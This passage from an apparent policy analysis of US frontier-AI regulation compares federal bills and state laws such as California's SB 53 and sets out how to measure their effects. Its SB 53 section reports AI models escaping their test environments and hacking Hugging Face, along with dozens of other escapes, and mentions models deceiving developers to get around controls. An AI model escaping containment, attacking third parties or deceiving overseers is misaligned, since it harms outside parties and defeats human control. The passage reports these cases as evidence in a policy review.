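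A regulatory market therefore still needs a competent public evaluator. Sexton adds that private verifiers would find it harder to use classified information but might be better protected from political pressure.

### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed four quite different bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The fourth, the Ban Superintelligence Act, goes much further.

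| Bill | Who reviews models | What lets the government stop a model | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The model has no approval | The model waits |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | A model that meets the standards can probably go ahead |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | Officials find the model dangerous | The model goes ahead |
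| Ban Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | An advanced model has no approval, or the model counts as superintelligent | The model waits |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is a true licensing bill, and Hashim and colleagues say it in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does.

SAFE splits the burden between developers and the government. Developers would have to meet federal standards, and evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. To block a model on other grounds, the Commerce Secretary would have to judge it unacceptably dangerous. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described emergency authority for cases of "serious and immediate danger". SAFE is the only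 one of the four bills with sponsors from both parties.

The SAFE draft would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which goes beyond what most licences do. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Liability makes sense under Shavell's conditions if a developer can trace what its agents did. It would be harder to apply to a case like the one at UK AISI in July, where the evaluator had switched off some safeguards and left the internet connected. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

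The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so the government must make its case against each model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Under the original version, Sexton explains, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model, even during development.

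The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk must be foreseeable and material, so officials don't have to wait for the harm to happen. But the harm must come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate cyberattacks costing $500,000 each would do $5 billion of damage without reaching the threshold. The risk must also be imminent, which is hard to establish with tests. They can show that a model could attack a power grid, but seldom that somebody is about to use it for that.

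The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It required transparency and incident reports from every covered developer, according to the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Those with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years also had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. Small developers of large models would therefore have escaped the audit, although they are the least able to pay for a disaster.

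The Ban Superintelligence Act requires no evidence that a particular model is dangerous. Bernie Sanders, an independent, sponsors it in the Senate, and its House sponsors include Greg Casar, a Democrat. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

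The department would have complete access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure, and its secretary could move the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology changed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Letting the secretary move the threshold would keep it up to date, but it would give one political appointee great power over the industry.

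The ban on superintelligence itself is permanent, so no evidence of safety would ever be enough to lift it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. On a broad reading, that might already cover some models on sale. A law with such heavy penalties would need a clearer definition.

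A Senate draft under negotiation in September also combined a duty of care with power to block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act all leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump has resisted recent calls for more oversight and could veto any of these bills.

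### Who should bear the burden of proof

MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act could lead to the same decision whenever the tests give a clear answer. The burden of proof matters when the planned release date arrives and officials are still unsure.

Suppose officials need one more month to find out whether a model is dangerous, and the delay would cost $250 million. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would cause $10 billion of harm that nobody could reverse. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above

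$250 million / $10 billion = 2.5%.

If the extra testing took a year, the delay would cost $3 billion and the chance would have to exceed 30% to justify it. If people could already download a similar model and the release added only a tenth of the harm, the chance would have to exceed 25% to justify even a one-month delay.

Requiring approval before release makes more sense for models with a new and dangerous capability, provided that reviews are quick. Most other models should be released unless officials find a reason to stop them. A law could combine the two approaches. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which the government has to go to court if it wants to stop the deal. A similar rule for frontier models would guarantee evaluators time without letting them delay a release indefinitely.

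### Evidence that would justify a licence

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed gathering evidence before designing a licensing system. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a federal testing programme to provide empirical results for regulatory decisions. Officials would then write a plan for overseeing advanced AI and would have to base any licensing requirements they recommended on the test data.

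Such a plan should recommend licensing if the evidence shows that:

1. some models could cause severe harm that nobody could stop by withdrawing them;
2. these models add much of the risk, and nobody can get similar capabilities elsewhere;
3. tests can separate dangerous models from harmless ones within weeks, with few enough errors to justify the delays;
4. standards, liability and a power to block particular releases have failed, or would act too late;
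5. the regulator can see what developers do and keep most unapproved models out of use.

An evaluator could collect much of this evidence during its normal work. It could compare each new model with those already available, retest older models after learning more about their dangers, and record how often its reviews ran past the planned release date.

Suppose six reviews ran late, the developers released the models anyway, and two of the models later proved dangerous. The observed rate would be 33%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 10% to 70%. Even with so few cases, the whole interval is above 2.5%, the threshold for waiting one more month. But the interval includes 30%, the threshold for waiting a year, so these cases would not show whether a year's wait was worthwhile.

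If the third condition failed, an approval agency would have to stop nearly every model or almost none. It would then be choosing only whether to impose a pause, and calling that pause a licence would mislead people about what the government knew.

Hacking currently comes closest to meeting the conditions, because evaluators can test for it and the leading closed models are some months ahead of open ones. But no American evaluator has yet had both compulsory access and a narrow statutory power to block a release, so nobody knows whether those would be enough. If they were not, licensing would best start with the publication of weights for models clearly more dangerous than any already available to download. A licence limited to that step would let developers sell access through their own servers while officials completed the review.

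## Checking whether a rule works

Suppose a state passes an AI safety law, and a year later developers publish twice as many safety documents as before. The law may have caused the increase, or they may have been about to publish more anyway. They may also have published more without changing how they build or test their models. An agency can rarely tell which of these happened unless it prepares before the law takes effect:

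1. Name the outcome that should change, and say how to measure it.
2. Measure it before developers start responding to the law.
3. Find a comparison group, usually developers that the law doesn't cover, to estimate what would have happened without it.
4. Set a date for the review.
5. Decide which results would lead to repeal and which to a tighter rule.

Without the last step, people can read almost any result as support for what they already believed. If harm falls, supporters can credit the law while opponents say it was unnecessary, and if harm rises, supporters can call it too weak while opponents call it useless.

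California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. California's has been in force for almost a year, so it offers the first American evidence of whether such laws work.

### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law lists topics for the framework but sets no minimum level of safety. With each new model, these larger developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

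Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. They must also report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give developers 72 hours to report an incident and doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers.

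Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework requirements start a year after the other main duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
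|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Developer must publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer must report serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

### Choosing an outcome and a baseline

The California legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The problem it named was that not all of them gave "consistent and sufficient" information. The number of published frameworks is a poor measure of the law's success, because most of them would exist without it.

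A checklist based on the law would be better. For each new model, the agency could record whether the developer stated the level of capability it considers dangerous, what its tests found, who outside the developer checked the results, and what the developer did in response.

The baseline should predate September 2025, when the governor signed the law, because developers then had three months to prepare before it took effect. California could still build one from old documents. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are less suitable, since a different panel of experts might grade the same company differently. Scoring the old and new documents together, with the dates hidden where possible, would avoid that problem.

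### What SB 53's first year showed

SB 53 should produce evidence for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Developers choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues call this a critical first step but say California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Two of the 13 authors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, one to Anthropic and one to California's Office of Emergency Services.

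AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states, also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a free-market think tank, so its support suggests that disclosure has backing well beyond the usual advocates of regulation.

The law has produced some documents, but they are hard to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published its framework in May, promising to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents for the company's next three major releases and alleges at least three violations.

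OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated GPT-6 Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the published documents. It is less certain whether OpenAI broke the law. That may depend on what it assessed internally, which the state's Attorney General could investigate.

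SB 53 may also not be the main reason OpenAI wrote the new framework. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names the same four dangers as the framework, including harmful manipulation, which is not among the catastrophic risks in the California law. An evaluator who credited California with the whole framework would probably overstate the law's effect.

The incident reports have been more disappointing. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting requirement and that OpenAI disclosed its own voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*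 (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the Hugging Face hack to be below the reporting threshold.

The threshold is very high. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. Like the original FRONTIER Act, SB 53 sets the figures for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without causing harm, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments limited some categories to actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

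The public doesn't know how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first official summary, which will give anonymous totals, isn't due until 2027. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, reports that the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in December 2026 that it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had met the threshold. The summary could therefore truthfully list no incidents for that year, even though companies disclosed dozens of cases of models escaping control.

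As for enforcement, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and the CalMatters story mentions none.

California is already planning to tighten the law. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed state safety standards, outside testing, wider incident reporting and power to shut down a model in an emergency. It would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Bauer-Kahan's bill would lower the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked for a narrower change that would extend the law to models still in training.

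These proposals came before the state had published any results from the existing law. That is reasonable for the reporting threshold, because one serious hack that no company had to report is enough to show the gap. It is less reasonable for state safety standards, because the first year showed that officials lacked information but did not show that developers would have behaved more safely under such standards.

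### Estimating the effect with a comparison group

Suppose an agency scores developers on a checklist of 30 disclosures. Covered developers made 4 of them on average before the law and 10 after it, while uncovered developers went from 3 to 5. The uncovered developers gained two without the law, so the agency assumes that the covered ones would have gained two as well. The estimated effect of the law is

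(10 − 4) − (5 − 3) = 4 disclosures.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the law with all six.

The estimate is unreliable if there are few firms. Suppose five covered developers gained 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18, and five uncovered developers gained 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The averages are six and two, so the estimated effect is four. Without the developer that gained 18, the covered average is three and the estimated effect is only one. The original result could also arise by chance fairly easily. If the law had no effect on any developer, and the ten were assigned to the two groups at random, the covered group's average would still be at least four higher about 7% of the time.

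The two groups may also differ in ways that affect the result. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with high revenue, and these companies have other reasons to disclose more, such as European law and pressure from large customers. If they would have made five more disclosures without the law, the law added only one. The agency can check for this by comparing the groups' trends in earlier years. It could also compare only developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, who are more alike, but there might be only one or two of them.

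Copying causes the opposite error. Suppose uncovered developers disclosed two more items only because the law had made disclosure normal in the industry. Without the law, neither group would have disclosed more, so the true effect on covered developers would be six items, and the estimate of four would be too low.

Copying is likely here. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate leading models across the whole country. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and a worse one for Texas, so comparing states would reveal very little. Chinese developers could serve as a comparison group, but they differ from American ones in many other ways.

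It might be better to compare different disclosures by the same companies. SB 53, for example, requires a summary of tests for catastrophic risk but not of tests for racial bias. If companies disclosed much more about catastrophic risk and little more about racial bias, the law would be a likely cause. But a company might move staff from work on bias to work on catastrophic risk, and the comparison would then overstate how much disclosure the law added.

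### Compliance, conduct and harm

Even a reliable estimate of four extra disclosures would show only that companies comply with the duty to publish, not that they changed their conduct, for example by running a test they would otherwise have skipped or delaying a release to fix a fault. Such changes may still not reduce harm, because the test could miss the real danger or criminals could switch to another model.

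So far, the evidence on SB 53 covers only compliance, and only the part that outsiders can see. Within days of the law taking effect, a Stanford Law School analysis, *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), argued that it requires companies to disclose their plans but does not verify that they follow them. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers supports this criticism. Unlike a voluntary promise, SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework, but somebody still has to detect the breach.

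That rule could also make the frameworks vaguer even as their number rises, because a developer reduces its legal risk by promising less. An evaluator should therefore count the testable commitments in these frameworks before and after the law. SB 53 makes this easier by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

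The Illinois audits should provide better evidence of how companies behave, because an auditor can compare a company's framework with its internal records. But the audits will check only whether a company did what it promised, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

Reduced harm will be the hardest to establish. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a law and 1% with it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is then 82% without the law and 90% with it. The law halves the annual risk, but ten years without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome either way. A review therefore has to rely on more common events, such as near misses per million hours of use. Wider reporting duties will raise the number of such events that officials hear about, even if no more occur.

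An agency could commit itself in advance to responses like these:

| Result at the review | Response |
|---|---|
| Required disclosures improve no more than other disclosures | Repeal or rewrite the duty |
| Disclosures improve, but developers do not do what they describe | Add outside checks and larger penalties |
| Developers do what they describe, but near misses per hour of use do not fall | Consider minimum safety standards |
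| Near misses fall after developers change their conduct | Keep the duty, and test whether a cheaper version would do |

The third result would need careful interpretation. More capable models might have caused more near misses without the law, so the law could be helping even if the rate stays flat.

### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a set day unless legislators renew it. Legislators then have to look at the results, and the rule's supporters have to show that it is worth keeping. Acting early is also less risky when officials can later drop the rule, so a temporary rule needs weaker evidence than a permanent one, as in the earlier two-period example.

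American drug regulation shows both the advantage and the drawback of periodic renewal. The law that lets the FDA charge companies for faster reviews lapses every five years unless Congress renews it. The agency reports on how quickly it works and negotiates new targets with the industry before each renewal. This produces regular data but also gives the companies that pay the fees repeated chances to influence the terms.

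Lobbying is a particular concern with an expiry date because opponents only have to delay the renewal vote to end the law, whereas they would need a majority to repeal a permanent one. Delay would be easiest after several years with few problems, even if the law was the reason there were so few.

Companies may also invest less in complying with a rule that might soon expire. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a system that automates its safety records and saves $3 million a year. If the rule is certain to last four years, the system saves $12 million and is worth buying. If the rule expires after two years, with an even chance of renewal for two more, the expected saving is only $9 million, so the developer keeps its old methods. The agency would then find that compliance was expensive, partly because of the expiry date.

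Laws that restrict regulation can also expire. A draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years after enactment, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). This would be less damaging than the ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025, because states would automatically get their powers back after three years. But if Congress passed the draft in 2027, it could block the Illinois audits before anyone learned whether they work.

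SB 53 has no expiry date. It requires the state's Department of Technology to conduct a yearly review, but only of which models and developers the law should cover. An easy improvement would be to extend that review to the definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident, which caused most of the trouble in 2026.

For cheap reporting duties, a regular review with a published response from the legislature seems better than an expiry date, because keeping the duties does little harm and a lapse would interrupt the data. Expiry dates suit more expensive duties, if they leave enough time to learn something. Illinois could reasonably set its audit requirement to expire, but no earlier than about 2031, when auditors should have completed at least two rounds and officials would have had time to compare them.
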